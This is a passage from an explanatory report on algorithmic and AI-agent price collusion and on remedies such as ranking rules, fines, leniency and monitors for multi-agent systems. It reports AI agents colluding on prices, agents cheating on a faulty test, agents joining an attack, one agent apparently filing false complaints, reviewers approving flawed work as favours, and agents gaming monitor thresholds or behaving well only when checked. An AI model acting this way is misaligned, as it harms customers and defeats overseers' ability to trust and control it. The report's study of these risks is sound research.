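Customers would have to trust buying software that someone else may control. Gal points out that websites can block automated buyers and that the big platforms are developing their own shopping assistants. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. If the customer's side pays for the buying algorithm, for instance with a share of the savings, its provider has less reason to steer customers towards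 expensive sellers.

Merger control can protect mavericks that already exist. Authorities usually learn of a merger only if the companies' turnover is large enough, so a big seller could buy a small one whose algorithm keeps undercutting everybody without the authorities finding out. Gal suggests also requiring companies to report mergers above a certain purchase price, as Germany does. She wants authorities to consider the risk of coordination in markets with more than three significant sellers, where they have usually assumed it is unlikely. She also warns that companies could use merger talks to show each other their pricing algorithms and then call off the merger.

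### Showing customers the cheaper sellers first

An online marketplace decides which offers customers see, so it can reward price cuts without paying anyone. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines two rules for doing this.

Under the simpler rule, the platform shows only the cheapest offers. If it shows just one offer in the four-seller market, a seller that undercuts the others by a cent gets every customer who buys, and sellers that compete will cut their prices to cost. The patience needed to sustain a coordinated price rises from 0.56 to 0.75. But the rule also gives customers fewer choices.

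| Offers customers see | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| All four, sellers coordinate | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| Cheapest one, sellers coordinate | 1.80 | 0.29 |
| All four, sellers compete | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| Cheapest one, sellers compete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cheapest two, sellers compete | 1.00 | 1.18 |

If the sellers are patient enough to keep coordinating, customers are worse off because the price falls too little to make up for the lost variety. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds however many offers the platform hides.

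Their second rule gives a seller that cuts its price a lasting advantage. The platform shows the cheapest seller and keeps showing it in later rounds, as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set cushion. The effect on coordination is easiest to see in steps, with a cushion of 0.15 and sellers that never charge less than their cost of 1.00:

1. Four sellers coordinate at 1.80, and the platform picks one of them at random each round. Each earns 0.138 a round on average.
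2. One seller cuts its price by a cent. The platform shows only this seller, which earns about 0.55 in that round.
3. The seller then lowers its price to 1.15. To displace it, a rival would have to charge less than 1.00 and lose money on every sale.
4. It keeps the customers and earns 0.145 in every later round, more than it earned by coordinating.

Undercutting is therefore profitable however patient the sellers are, and since any of them could do it first, they cannot keep the price at 1.80. Sufficiently patient sellers can ordinarily sustain a high price because they can punish undercutting, but this rule protects the undercutter from punishment.

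In a 2020 working-paper version, Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning programs with a patience of 0.95. Without a rule, the programs charged 1.68, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. The simpler rule lowered prices by 7 per cent but reduced consumer surplus by about 7 per cent. The second rule, with a cushion of 0.30, lowered prices by about 18 per cent and raised consumer surplus by 25 per cent. When the products were closer substitutes, consumer surplus rose by 35 per cent under the simpler rule and 75 per cent under the second.

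These best results depended on details that the theory ignores. The second rule worked best when 96 per cent of customers saw a single seller and the rest saw both. When it applied to all customers, prices jumped back up. Johnson and colleagues think this is because a hidden seller then sells nothing whatever it charges, so its program can't learn that a lower price would help. Customers did much better, gaining 50 per cent, when the programs kept track of which seller had the advantage. A platform should therefore tell sellers how its rule works.

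Johnson and colleagues also varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. Across 10,000 combinations of these settings, the second rule helped customers in 68 per cent of cases and the simpler rule in 13 per cent. With three sellers, the figures were 98 per cent and zero.

### Rules that a platform learns

Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, had a learning program design the rule. The program set a maximum price, and the platform hid any seller that charged more. Two Q-learning sellers adapted to each version of the rule for 50,000 rounds. The program then received a reward equal to the consumer surplus over the next 30 rounds. The delay matters because a rule that works well at first may work badly once sellers have adjusted to it.

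After 50 million rounds of training, the platform showed customers both sellers, and both sellers charged the lowest available price that covered their costs. Customers had low prices and a full choice of sellers, which neither of Johnson and colleagues' rules achieves. The program did about as well when it had only the information a real platform would have.

But a maximum price only works if it suits the sellers' costs. When Brero and colleagues raised the cost from 1.00 to 1.38 or 1.67, a fixed maximum hid every seller, leaving customers nothing to buy. A more flexible rule, which took current prices into account, worked much better if sellers had sometimes charged random prices during its training. A platform can't rely on sellers to report their own costs, because they could exaggerate them, as they could in an outcome audit. The experiment was small, with two sellers and five possible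 prices, and its programs started learning afresh whenever the rule changed.

Real marketplaces influence competition through their search results. Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues, in *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, studied a major redesign of eBay's product search and found that showing customers fewer offers can increase competition under some conditions. Their model covers sellers who compete, so it supports the simpler rule only where sellers are not coordinating.

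A platform may have little reason to adopt these rules. If it takes a percentage of sales, lower prices reduce its income from each customer. Johnson and colleagues calculate that, in their main setting, each 1 per cent gain in consumer surplus would have to attract about 2 per cent more customers for the platform to break even on the second rule. With closer substitutes, 0.3 per cent more customers would be enough.

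Ranking rules can also raise prices on other sites. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2025), in *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing*, show that a ranking based on past sales can have the same effect as a contract that forbids sellers to charge less on other sites. A seller that offers a discount on its own website loses sales on the platform and therefore drops in the ranking.

Platforms also supply pricing tools, which can work against a good ranking rule. In an experiment described in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models wrote a complete pricing rule before each of five repeated games. The rules GLM-5 wrote with reasoning enabled led to higher prices than those written by any other model or any group of people.

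### Slower price changes

Governments can also limit how often or how quickly sellers change their prices. Austria has done this for petrol since 2009. According to Gal, a station may lower its price immediately but must wait 24 hours before raising it in response to a rival.

The Austrian rule makes it even more expensive to lead a price increase, because other stations have to wait a day before they can follow. But stations can still match a price cut immediately, as German stations with pricing software did. The rule should therefore be better at preventing high prices than at bringing them down. Gal notes that it may also discourage cuts, because a station can't quickly reverse one, but she doesn't estimate its effect on prices.

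A limit on all price changes would slow punishment too. Gal mentions a proposal by Paolo Siciliani that platforms let sellers change prices only at set times, such as twice a day. This would remove the advantage of a seller whose software reacts faster than its rivals' and slow down programs that learn by trial and error. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take more than a thousand years at two rounds a day. But a vendor could train its program in a simulated market first, and the GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues were charging high prices within 300 rounds, which would take only five months. Delaying punishment by half a day would also matter little to a company that cares about next year's profit.

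Gal's own version is a price freeze, which she offers as a thought experiment. When an authority suspects coordination, it picks a seller at random and forbids that seller to change its high price for a while. The others can then take its customers by charging less. The risk of being picked should also deter sellers from charging high prices. In her example, a seller with a one in five chance of losing $1 million would give up as much as $200,000 in profit to avoid the risk.

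The freeze works poorly if the remaining sellers keep coordinating. With one of the four sellers frozen at 2.05, the best joint price for the other three is about 1.89. If a subsidised disruptor charged 1.33 instead, that price would fall to 1.55. An authority using the freeze would also have to explain to the public why it had forbidden a seller to lower its prices.

### Sealed bids

Gal describes another proposal, by William Bishop, that would require each seller in a suspicious market to submit a secret price and keep it for a long time. A seller that bid too high would lose its customers until the next round of bids. Buyers who award contracts can get a similar effect from an ordinary sealed-bid auction.

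Suppose three contractors could each do a job for 100, and the town that needs it would pay up to 150. They agree to choose one of themselves at random to win each job at 150. In an open auction, a contractor who cheats by bidding 149 gains nothing, because the chosen winner can see the bid and go lower. With sealed bids, the cheat wins the job and earns 49. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites this difference as a reason competition authorities often recommend sealed bids.

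Cheating stays secret only until the chosen winner learns that it has lost. Each contractor expects to earn about 16.7 per job from the agreement, so if cheating ended the agreement for good, a patience of 0.75 would be enough to deter it. Contractors who meet every month are usually more patient than that. If one job is ten times the usual size, the patience required rises to 0.97. Sealed bids therefore work best for large, infrequent contracts. They also can't prevent bidders from making similar offers as a result of running the same model.

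### Newcomers in groups of AI agents

The operator of a platform for AI agents can make most of these changes without a law or a subsidy. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly add new agents, retire others, shuffle agents between groups, rotate the ones that oversee the rest, and have agents act without seeing each other's current choices. They do not test these proposals. They warn that agents may still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions, and that the restrictions can get in the way of useful teamwork.

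A disruptor is cheap for a company that owns all the agents, because it doesn't need to earn a profit. In a marketplace where agents trade for different owners, somebody has to supply the goods the disruptor sells. A platform where agents sell computing time could offer time on some of its own machines at cost, but only a large supply would force the other sellers to respond. A newcomer told to maximise profit may charge only a little less than the colluding agents, as it would in any other market.

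When agents coordinate by copying one another, breaking up the coordination takes a different kind of newcomer, because an ordinary one copies the group too. With the values used earlier to illustrate the formula of De Marzo and colleagues (β = 2 and h = 0.1), an agent that joins a group united behind the second opinion adopts it 97 per cent of the time, although on its own it would lean slightly towards the first. An operator could replace every member, one at a time, and the group would still hold the same opinion.

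Agents that never change their minds have a much larger effect. The same formula implies that the old majority collapses once about a tenth of the group always holds the opposing opinion. That share would be higher if the majority had a stronger pull on the other agents. De Marzo and colleagues used 35 such agents to convert a group of 50. In Vaid's networks, planted honest agents that posted warnings greatly slowed the spread of cheating but did not stop it.

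A newcomer is therefore likely to break up the misconduct if its own conduct is fixed, the others can see that conduct, and they gain nothing by ignoring it. It is likely to join in if it learns the job from the group's records, or if the operator judges it by results that the misconduct improves. An operator should remove examples of accepted cheating from those records before bringing in new agents. Newcomers that run the same model as the existing agents will also do little to reduce correlated behaviour, since they would probably make the same choices.

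### Reshuffling agents and changing their rules

Reshuffling works only until the agents learn to collude again, and the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues did so much faster than they had the first time. An operator would have to reshuffle again before that happens, which may not be practical with language models that can settle on a high price in their first few rounds together.

Rotation suits reviewers better than programmers, because a reviewer can often judge work without knowing its history, while a programmer who leaves takes knowledge of the project along. If the operator draws each reviewer at random from a pool of ten, a reviewer that passes bad work as a favour has a one in ten chance of reviewing the same worker's next submission, so the two can hardly form a private arrangement. The pool should contain different models, because ten copies of one model might all do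 the same favour.

Sealed decisions are also easy to adopt. If three agents review a program, each can record its verdict before it sees the others', so the second and third can't copy the first. The only drawback is that the agents can't discuss the program beforehand, but they can still discuss it afterwards, with the original verdicts on record.

Johnson and colleagues' rules apply directly to marketplaces where AI agents sell to each other's owners, because the platform can rank offers by price there too. Inside a company, the equivalent would be to give more work to agents that outperform the group, which is safe only if the company measures performance well. On Vaid's programming problem, only agents that cheated passed the faulty test, so a rule that favoured passing code would have given them all the work.

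An operator can test whether a new rule helps by applying it to a random half of its groups of agents and comparing misconduct and work quality between the two halves. A government that changes the rules for every petrol station in a country has no such comparison group.

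## Do bans, penalties and rewards for reporting work?

Changing the rules of a market leaves sellers free to use any pricing software. Some American legislatures have gone further and banned certain software, or certain ways of using it. Authorities can also fine sellers for colluding and reward the first to report it.

### Three laws on pricing software

San Francisco has the simplest ban. Its ordinance, *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited*, forbids landlords to use software that draws on competitors' non-public data to advise on rents or on leaving a flat empty, and forbids anyone to sell them such software. The ban applies even if the data is anonymised, but reports that only publish aggregated rents remain legal. The penalty is up to $1,000 per flat per month, so a landlord that used the software for 100 flats for a year could owe $1.2 million. Tenants and tenants' groups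 can sue landlords, but only the City Attorney can sue the software's seller.

New York's statewide law forbids anyone to operate or license software that performs a "coordinating function" among landlords, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*. It also treats a landlord who sets rents in the forbidden way "knowingly or with reckless disregard" (quoted in Rosen, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing*) as party to an unlawful agreement. Plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove the agreement separately, as they normally would.

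California's law applies to every market, not just housing. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* reports that the law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. The law therefore doesn't cover a seller's own in-house program. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that it makes no exception for shared tools that use only public data.

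| | San Francisco | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 2024 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Markets | Rented homes | Rented homes | All |
| Illegal conduct | Selling or using software that advises on rents with non-public competitor data | Operating or licensing software that coordinates landlords, or knowingly or recklessly setting rents with it | Using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices |
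| Proof of a conspiracy needed? | No | No | Yes, except for coercion |

California's law has the broadest wording, but its main prohibition may change little. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation requires a conspiracy or coercion, and the state's older competition law may already have covered most such cases. The law doesn't define coercion, though legislative materials suggest that it includes penalising a firm that declines a recommended price.

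The law's new pleading standard could matter more than its more conspicuous parts. Plaintiffs in California no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. That should help them get past the pleading requirement that *Twombly* set for collusion cases in federal court. However, federal courts may not apply the easier standard, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). A companion law raises the penalties.

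### Outright bans and case-by-case judgement

American lawyers call an outright prohibition a per se rule. If a court finds that the forbidden conduct took place, it doesn't ask whether the conduct did harm. Under the alternative, the rule of reason, the court examines the purpose and effects of the conduct in its market.

Whether to ban a practice or review each case depends on how often the practice is harmful and how much a review costs. Suppose landlords use 100 pricing programs, of which 60 cost tenants $1 million a year each and 40 save them $500,000 each. Banning all of them leaves tenants $40 million better off. A review that judges each program correctly 90 per cent of the time would stop 54 harmful programs and four useful ones, for a gain of $52 million. The review is better than the ban only if it costs less than $120,000 per program, which is not much for a competition case with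 expert witnesses.

Hartline and colleagues use San Francisco's ordinance as their example of an outright ban and object that it also bans programs that promote competition. They describe it as covering all algorithmic rent-setting, but it still allows a landlord to use a program that relies on the landlord's own records and public asking rents. The objection therefore applies only to useful programs that need competitors' confidential data, and there are probably far fewer of those.

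The narrow wording leaves out programs that reach high prices by watching public ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) makes this criticism of a 2024 federal bill that would have banned pricing algorithms using or trained on non-public competitor data. The paper's simulated programs colluded using only public prices.

An outright rule can apply to outcomes rather than ban a type of software. Hartline and colleagues, for example, propose an outcome audit under which a seller that fails breaks the law whatever its reasons. They accept that the authority may still need case-by-case judgement to decide what costs a seller could plausibly have. It would be sensible to prohibit outright the conduct that an authority can recognise easily and that has few good uses, such as pooling competitors' confidential records, and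 to look more closely at the rest.

### How large must a fine be?

A fine makes it less profitable to hold a high price. Take the four-seller market again, with M, D and C standing for the profits from monopoly pricing, the best undercut and competition. Suppose each seller that holds the high price expects to lose f a round in fines, and a seller that undercuts escapes them. The patience condition becomes

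δ ≥ (D − M + f) / (D − C)

An expected fine of 0.06 a round raises the patience needed to sustain collusion from 0.56 to 0.78. At 0.12, the fine cancels the difference between monopoly and competitive profit, so no amount of patience is enough.

These are expected fines, so the actual fine has to be much larger if the authority rarely catches anyone. If the authority has a one in ten chance of catching the sellers in any round, each seller would have to pay about 1.2, or six rounds of monopoly profit. At one in a hundred, each would have to pay sixty rounds of profit. San Francisco's maximum penalty would outweigh a rent increase of $100 a month if a landlord expected to pay it for at least one flat-month in ten.

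A seller that undercuts a cartel usually remains liable for its earlier part in it. Since the seller faces about the same fine for past conduct whether it keeps the cartel's price or cuts it, the fine discourages sellers from starting a cartel but does little to break one up.

Fines also work only if somebody takes them into account. If a fine arrived three years after the collusion and the seller entered it into a Q-learning program as a loss, the program would lower its estimate of whatever price it was charging that day. The seller can respond to the fine by changing its software, but the software can't adjust on its own unless the penalty comes quickly.

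### A penalty inside the learning rule

Chica and colleagues put the penalty into the program's learning rule. They simulated two platforms that each serve both buyers and sellers, as a video site serves viewers and advertisers, and that set a price for each side. Users valued a platform more when more people joined it. Q-learning programs chose the prices, and after each round the researchers subtracted

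ρ × [ max(p_b − avg_b, 0) + max(p_s − avg_s, 0) ]

from the profit that the program learned from. Here p_b and p_s are the platform's prices for buyers and sellers, avg_b and avg_s are the averages across both platforms, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. A platform pays only if it charges more than the average.

Without a penalty, the collusion index was above 0.7 when users cared strongly about who else had joined. It fell by more than half, to about 0.3, once the penalty ρ reached 0.2 in one setting and 0.3 in another. The programs reached the same index when users didn't care at all who else had joined. Larger penalties pushed the index below zero.

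Two platforms that charge the same high price are both at the average and pay no penalty, a gap the simulations don't reveal. The penalty discourages charging more than a rival, which makes it harder to lead prices upwards or to keep a price high after a rival has cut its own. It would do nothing at the start of a market like Lee's, where every copy of Gemini opened at 3.00. It would also punish an honest seller with a better product or higher costs.

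It's also unclear what kind of collusion the penalty broke up. The programs had a patience of 0.05, so all future profit together counted for about a twentieth as much as one round's profit. The threat of a price war can hardly explain high prices when future profit counts for so little, although Chica and colleagues believe the collusion was genuine. The penalty may have worked by steering the learning process away from high prices.

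A platform has no reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily. The subtraction affects only what the program learns, so a platform that removed the penalty would earn more and keep the money. Chica and colleagues say that regulators would have to enforce it, and the right value of ρ differs from market to market.

### Enforcement compared with a written prohibition

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the most detailed test of penalties for language models, in a market where companies colluded by dividing two products between them. They ran the market 90 times each without rules, with a written prohibition in the prompt, and with a system of sanctions. The prohibition banned coordinating output with competitors, specialising in one product while leaving the other to a rival, and restricting output to raise prices. It included a warning that someone might be monitoring the agents' decisions, but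 set no consequences for violations.

The system of sanctions followed rules that the researchers published in a file and fixed before each run. It worked in four steps:

1. A monitoring program examined the public results of the market. It looked for large simultaneous changes in output, outputs that stayed unusually similar for several rounds, one company dominating a product, and a company concentrating on one product.
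2. If a measure crossed its threshold, the program opened a case and attached the evidence.
3. The published rules determined which sanction the company's current status allowed.
4. A second program checked that the step was legal, applied it, and recorded it in a log that nobody could alter. The next prompt told both companies where each of them stood.

The monitor was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, so no language model had to decide whether the companies intended to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds so that the monitor would rarely flag an innocent company, which meant it would miss some collusion early on.

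A company first received a warning. If the signs continued, it paid 35 per cent of its profit for the round, then 75 per cent, then all of it, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders could lose the right to produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The escalation is important because, in the four-seller market, a 35 per cent fine that was certain to be imposed would still leave each colluding seller with a profit of 0.131, well above the competitive profit of 0.0815. A 75 per cent fine would leave it with 0.050, which is below the competitive profit.

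After two clean rounds, companies could also earn a credit that lowered their fine by one step, but only if neither product was too concentrated. The concentration limit corresponded to one company making about 77 per cent of a product.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
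| Average score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The difference in average score between no rules and the written prohibition was small enough that chance could explain it.

The threat of sanctions alone didn't deter the agents. Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no sanctions. The agents mostly changed course after they had started paying fines. That delay is tolerable when a fine comes within a few rounds, but less so when it takes years.

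The experiment also measured success by much the same signs that the monitor punished. Each prompt advised companies to "diversify across commodities", and companies that diversified then scored better. Two companies could have scored well by making both products while limiting the total output of each, and customers would still have overpaid. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Lower profits don't settle the matter, because fines may account for part of the drop.

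None of the three conditions included the regular notices without the fines, so some of the improvement may come from the guidance in the notices. An agent that is told every round that it is "under review" and what it must do to recover has much more guidance than one that reads a general prohibition.

### Why did a prompt work in another experiment?

Keppo and colleagues found that telling pricing agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, could sharply lower their prices. They used agents running GPT-5 mini and ran each condition five times. Two patient agents charged 2.31 without the instruction and 1.04 with it, which is below the competitive price of 1.47 and just above the unit cost of 1.00.

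Those agents priced far below the competitive level. According to the demand formula, each earned about 0.02 a round, a tenth of the competitive profit, and either could have more than tripled that by raising its own price to about 1.32. Two short-sighted agents had charged nearly the same low price without any instruction. GPT-5 mini may therefore have responded to the order to avoid collusion by ignoring the long run.

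The same model did the opposite in the production market, where pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored 2.93 without the written prohibition and 3.60 with it. The prohibition named the exact behaviour that the agents then showed, so vague wording can't explain the result.

A more likely explanation is what the agents had to do to obey. A seller can avoid collusion on price by charging less. In the production market, each company could make one product more cheaply than its rival, and obeying meant making more of the other product. The prohibition also included an instruction for each company to maximise its own profit, so an agent could specialise and treat this as a sensible use of its cost advantage.

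The two studies also measured different things. Keppo and colleagues measured prices, while the collusion score did not include prices or total output. The written prohibition lowered total profit by about 4 per cent, so the agents may have competed slightly harder in ways the score didn't measure. Trying both prompts in both markets would help separate these explanations.

Even a prompt that works is a weak basis for regulation. If a rival's agent follows the instruction and charges 1.04, a seller gains by deleting the instruction from its own agent's prompt. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that authorities could check which prompts firms use. But a company that wants to stay within the law loses little by adding the instruction and watching how its prices change.

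### Rewarding the first to confess

Cartel members know more about their cartel than any investigator does. Leniency programmes exploit this by granting immunity to the first member that confesses and provides evidence. Members that confess later get smaller reductions in their penalties, so each has a reason to confess first.

Idowu and colleagues give the European trucks cartel as an example. The manufacturers had coordinated prices for medium and heavy trucks and delayed passing on the cost of meeting emissions rules. In 2016 the European Commission fined them €2.93 billion. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions based on when and how much they had cooperated.

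Immunity solves the problem that an ordinary fine leaves, because a seller can escape its past liability by leaving the cartel. In the four-seller market, at a patience of 0.9, holding the price is worth 0.92 more than undercutting, or about four and a half rounds of monopoly profit. If undercutting also brings immunity, the seller will undercut once the fine it expects to avoid exceeds that amount. A seller that fears a rival is about to confess will act sooner.

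In its current form, immunity for reporting collusion doesn't work when the collusion is tacit. If prices are high because programs have reacted to one another, the seller has usually broken no law, so it needs no immunity, and it has no secret meeting to report.

Banerjee proposed a version in 2023 that requires no confession. Under the "two-stage price drop" rule, as Idowu and colleagues describe it, the authority watches for a seller that cuts its price below the collusive level. If the others then drop their prices to punish that seller, the authority compensates it for the lost revenue. If the authority guarantees the seller its old profit of 0.201 for as long as the punishment lasts, undercutting earns 0.355 once and at least 0.201 in every later period. That is more than the seller would earn by holding its price, however much it values future profits. Every seller therefore wants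 to undercut first, prices fall to the competitive level, and in theory the authority never pays anything.

The rule has to distinguish punishment from honest price matching, or the authority would subsidise ordinary price cuts. The size of the rivals' price cuts is a clue, as in the forced-undercut test, but judging it requires a good estimate of demand. Sellers might also take turns colluding and cutting their prices to collect the money.

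A Q-learning program learns only from its own profits, so the authority's promise of payment cannot affect it until the authority pays. The program would have to undercut, be punished and receive the payment many times before it learned that undercutting was safe. A language model can read about the guarantee in its prompt. But the guarantee would make little difference to either if punishment was never the reason for the high price, as the sceptics argue for Q-learning.

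### Can an AI agent report collusion?

Leniency depends on participants knowing what they are doing. Idowu and colleagues ask how an agent could confess if nothing inside it corresponds to the idea of collusion. A Q-learning program certainly couldn't confess, because it has only a table of numbers.

Language models vary more in whether they could report collusion. Opus 4.8 called its own price agreement collusion, so it clearly could have reported the agreement. The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' study wrote about avoiding price wars, which an honest manager might also do. If asked whether it was colluding, such an agent would probably deny it sincerely.

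An overseer would do better to ask each agent for facts, such as what it expects its rivals to do if it cuts its price by 10 per cent, or which messages from other agents affected its last decision. The agent can answer without judging its own conduct, and the overseer can compare the answers with the logs. Banerjee's rule doesn't require the agent to judge its conduct either, since a price cut is visible whatever the agent thinks it means.

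Agents may also report others falsely, or simply to hurt a competitor, as GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have done to Opus 5 in Vending-Bench Arena. An agent can easily write a thousand complaints, and checking them could overwhelm the overseer.

One defence is to charge for reports that turn out to be wrong. Say a report that the overseer upholds earns a reward R, one that it rejects costs B, and the overseer mistakenly upholds a false report with probability u. False reports lose money on average if

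B > R × u / (1 − u)

If the overseer wrongly upholds one false report in ten, B has to exceed a ninth of R to make false reporting unprofitable on average. An honest reporter who convinces the overseer four times out of five still gains on average as long as B is less than four times R, so a wide range of values for B would work. The overseer should also not suspend anyone based on a report alone, because removing a competitor for a week could be worth more to the reporter than the reward.

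Rewards might not be necessary. Claude Opus 5.5 consistently reported Vaid's faulty test, and some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Agents like these need a channel that reaches a person and protection from retaliation by the group. Idowu and colleagues warn that rewarding reports could make matters worse if agents started looking for misconduct instead of doing their work.

### What is a penalty for an AI agent?

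A fine deters a company because it takes the company's own money, but an agent owns nothing, and the fines in the production experiment were numbers in its prompt. They worked because the agents were instructed to maximise profit, and the fines meant that specialising no longer served that goal. The same fines would not affect an agent whose task was to repair software.

A developer can instead penalise collusion during training, which changes how the model acts in later tasks. This is the closest equivalent to the method of Chica and colleagues. The model may learn to avoid only the forms of collusion that the detector catches and keep colluding in other ways. Heavy penalties could also discourage useful teamwork between agents.

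Restrictions don't depend on the agent's goals. Idowu and colleagues suggest closing an agent's communication channels, removing its access to shared memory or tools, confining it to low-value transactions, or excluding it altogether. An agent without access to the shared record can't copy from it, whether or not losing access works as a punishment. This assumes that the excluded agent can't return as a new copy.

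Agents that copy one another need a stronger penalty than withheld approval, since some of Vaid's agents copied even cheats that had been rejected. Penalties are least useful against correlated behaviour, because the agents aren't responding to one another. Giving them different inputs, as Ezaki and colleagues did, should work better.

The monitor of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would transfer best to marketplaces where agents trade for different owners, because the results are public and the platform can deduct a fine immediately. A software team has no equivalent of market share, so its overseer would need other measurable signs, such as code written to fit a particular test, and a person to examine the flagged cases.

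### Should the developer or the deploying firm pay?

Human liability is still necessary when software is penalized, because people decide which agent to use and what to tell it. In an Australian cartel case that Idowu and colleagues cite, the court fined two waste companies and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. A sanction on a pricing program would not give a manager the same reason to be careful.

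The firm that uses the agent should always give up the extra profit, even if it didn't know what the agent was doing. Otherwise it would benefit from not looking. Returning the profit isn't a punishment, so it is fair even when nobody expected the behaviour. Idowu and colleagues worry about penalising firms for conduct they never programmed, and that concern applies to fines on top of the repayment.

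Whoever could have prevented the collusion should pay a further fine. The deploying firm should pay it if it wrote a prompt that encouraged high prices, gave the agent a private channel to competitors, or ignored a warning from its own monitoring. New York's "reckless disregard" standard would cover a landlord that deliberately avoided finding out how its software worked.

The developer is the better target for a penalty if its own tests showed that a model forms cartels and it sold the model for pricing without disclosing this. A single customer can't easily discover the problem, since it sees only its own agent in its own market. The developer also doesn't receive the collusive profit, so a fine much smaller than that profit might be enough to make it fix the model or warn its customers.

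A vendor that collects data from competing clients and advises all of them has more control than any one client. San Francisco and New York hold both the vendor and the landlord liable. This seems right, because a landlord can't see what the vendor does with other clients' records, and the vendor can't force a landlord to follow its advice.

Customers shouldn't have to work out which of these companies was at fault before they get their money back. They could claim from the seller they paid, and the seller could then recover its loss from the vendor or developer if either was at fault. The seller would have a reason to keep records of the prompt, the model version and the agent's decisions, because it would need them to recover its loss.

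## Where does the comparison between cartels and AI agents break down?

Competition law can hold a seller liable because a seller has a name, an owner and money to lose. An AI agent has no money, and its operator can replace it with a copy in seconds. Idowu and colleagues still take five kinds of measures used against human collusion and try to find an equivalent of each for AI agents. Their work is conceptual, so it suggests measures an overseer could try but includes no experiments to test whether they work.

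The difficulties are easiest to see outside a market. Suppose a company has some agents write changes to its software and others review them. A change goes into the product once a reviewer approves it, and the undesired outcome is that reviewers approve flawed changes. Applied to this case, the five kinds of measure might look like this:

| Kind of measure | Against cartels | In code review |
|---|---|---|
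| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from public contracts | Restrict a reviewer to low-risk changes, or suspend it |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess | Reward an agent that reports a bad approval |
| Monitoring and auditing | Screens of prices and bids | Log messages, recheck approved changes |
| Market design | Sealed bids, new entrants | Hide other reviewers' verdicts, change reviewers often |
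| Governance | Independent monitors, staff rotation | Keep the team that tunes the agents from setting the approval rules |

Idowu and colleagues name four obstacles. It may be impossible to tell which agent caused a joint outcome. Agents can be copied or modified with almost no effort. Harmful cooperation can look like useful cooperation, and agents may adapt to detection methods. The code-review case shows a more basic problem, which is that most market remedies depend on assumptions about sellers that may not hold for agents.

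### No competitive price to compare with

In the four-seller market, an auditor who knows costs and demand can calculate the competitive price, 1.33, and measure how far the sellers' prices exceed it. Code review has no such benchmark, so the approval rate alone doesn't show what share of flaws reviewers catch. Suppose they approve 96 per cent of changes and never reject a sound one. They catch four flaws in five if 5 per cent of changes are flawed, but only two in five if 10 per cent are.

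The company can find out more by planting flaws it knows about and counting how many the reviewers catch. It still has to decide how many they ought to catch, since stricter reviewers also reject more sound changes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are flawed. Reviewers that catch 80 per cent of the flaws and reject 2 per cent of sound changes stop 40 flaws and 19 sound changes. If pressure from the overseer makes them catch 90 per cent of the flaws but reject 15 per cent of sound changes, they stop five more flaws and about 124 more sound changes. That may be worthwhile for a payment system, but it probably isn't for an internal dashboard. Somebody has to choose the right amount of scrutiny, whereas the competitive price in a market is determined by sellers' self-interest.

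The company also can't treat contact between writers and reviewers as suspicious. A reviewer that explains a flaw, waits for the correction and then approves the change is doing its job. If the company cut off that contact, it would lose much of the value of reviewing. Idowu and colleagues also point out that agents that can't communicate may have no way to report misconduct they are part of.

A better test is whether the reviewer treats its usual writer differently. The company could submit the same 100 planted flaws twice to fresh copies of the reviewer, once under the usual writer's name and once under a stranger's. If the reviewer caught 80 flaws under the stranger's name and 55 under the usual writer's, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. If it missed the same flaws both times, favouritism would be an unlikely explanation, and the reviewer might share the writer's blind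 spots. According to Idowu and colleagues, the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents is telling coordination from this kind of correlation.

Agents may also learn to recognise planted flaws, or to behave well only when a check seems likely. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest random audits in addition to those that a warning sign triggers. Random audits also keep the work manageable. If a company approves 2,000 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to recheck each one, rechecking them all would take 500 hours, but rechecking a random 2 per cent would take only 10. If 100 of the 2,000 approved changes were flawed, the sample would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The person would still have to spot the flaw, which is hard if the agents write better code than the people checking it.

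### One owner and a poorly measured gain

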